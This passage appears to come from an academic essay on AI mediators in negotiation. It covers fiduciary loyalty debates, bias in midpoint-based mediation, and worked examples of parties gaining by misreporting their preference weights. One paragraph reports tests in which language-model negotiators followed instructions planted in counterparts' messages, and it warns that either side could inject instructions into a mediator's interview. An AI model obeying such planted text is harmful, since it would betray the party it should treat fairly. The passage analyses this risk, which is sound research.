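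A legal duty of loyalty could forbid such uses, but scholars disagree about whether it would work. Lina Khan and David Pozen argue that a company cannot be loyal to its users when it must also serve its shareholders, and that the fiduciary label may mainly serve to prevent stricter regulation. Andrew Tuch replies that the law already handles people who owe duties to several parties. Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker for a mediator that serves two people in one transaction and does not make money from their information. Their reasoning would not apply to a mediator run by an online marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale, since the marketplace would profit from higher prices.

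A mediator can also favour one side unintentionally. Chalamish and Kraus acknowledge that AutoMed favours a negotiator who refuses to compromise, because it looks for a middle ground between the latest offers. If a buyer raises an offer from $2,000 to $2,600 while the seller stays at $3,000, the midpoint rises from $2,500 to $2,800. In Liu's tests, language models negotiating for one client followed instructions planted in the counterpart's messages in 5% to 57% of cases. A language-model mediator reads text from both sides, so either side could plant an instruction in its interview with the mediator.

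Letting both sides reject the proposal limits the damage from bias and false reports, but a side can still gain by lying. Suppose A and B from the three-issue example first agree that A wins delivery and warranty, which gives A 0.4 and B 0.2. If both were honest, a mediator that maximises the product of their further gains would propose giving A price and delivery, for utilities of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. But if B claims weights of 0.4 for price, 0.4 for delivery and 0.2 for warranty, that proposal appears to make B worse off, so the mediator gives A only price. A then gets 0.6 and B gets 0.8.

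A would accept, since 0.6 is still better than 0.4. If A had also exaggerated, claiming weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the mediator would have found no change that seemed to help both, and they would have kept their first deal, with less than half the total value they could have had.
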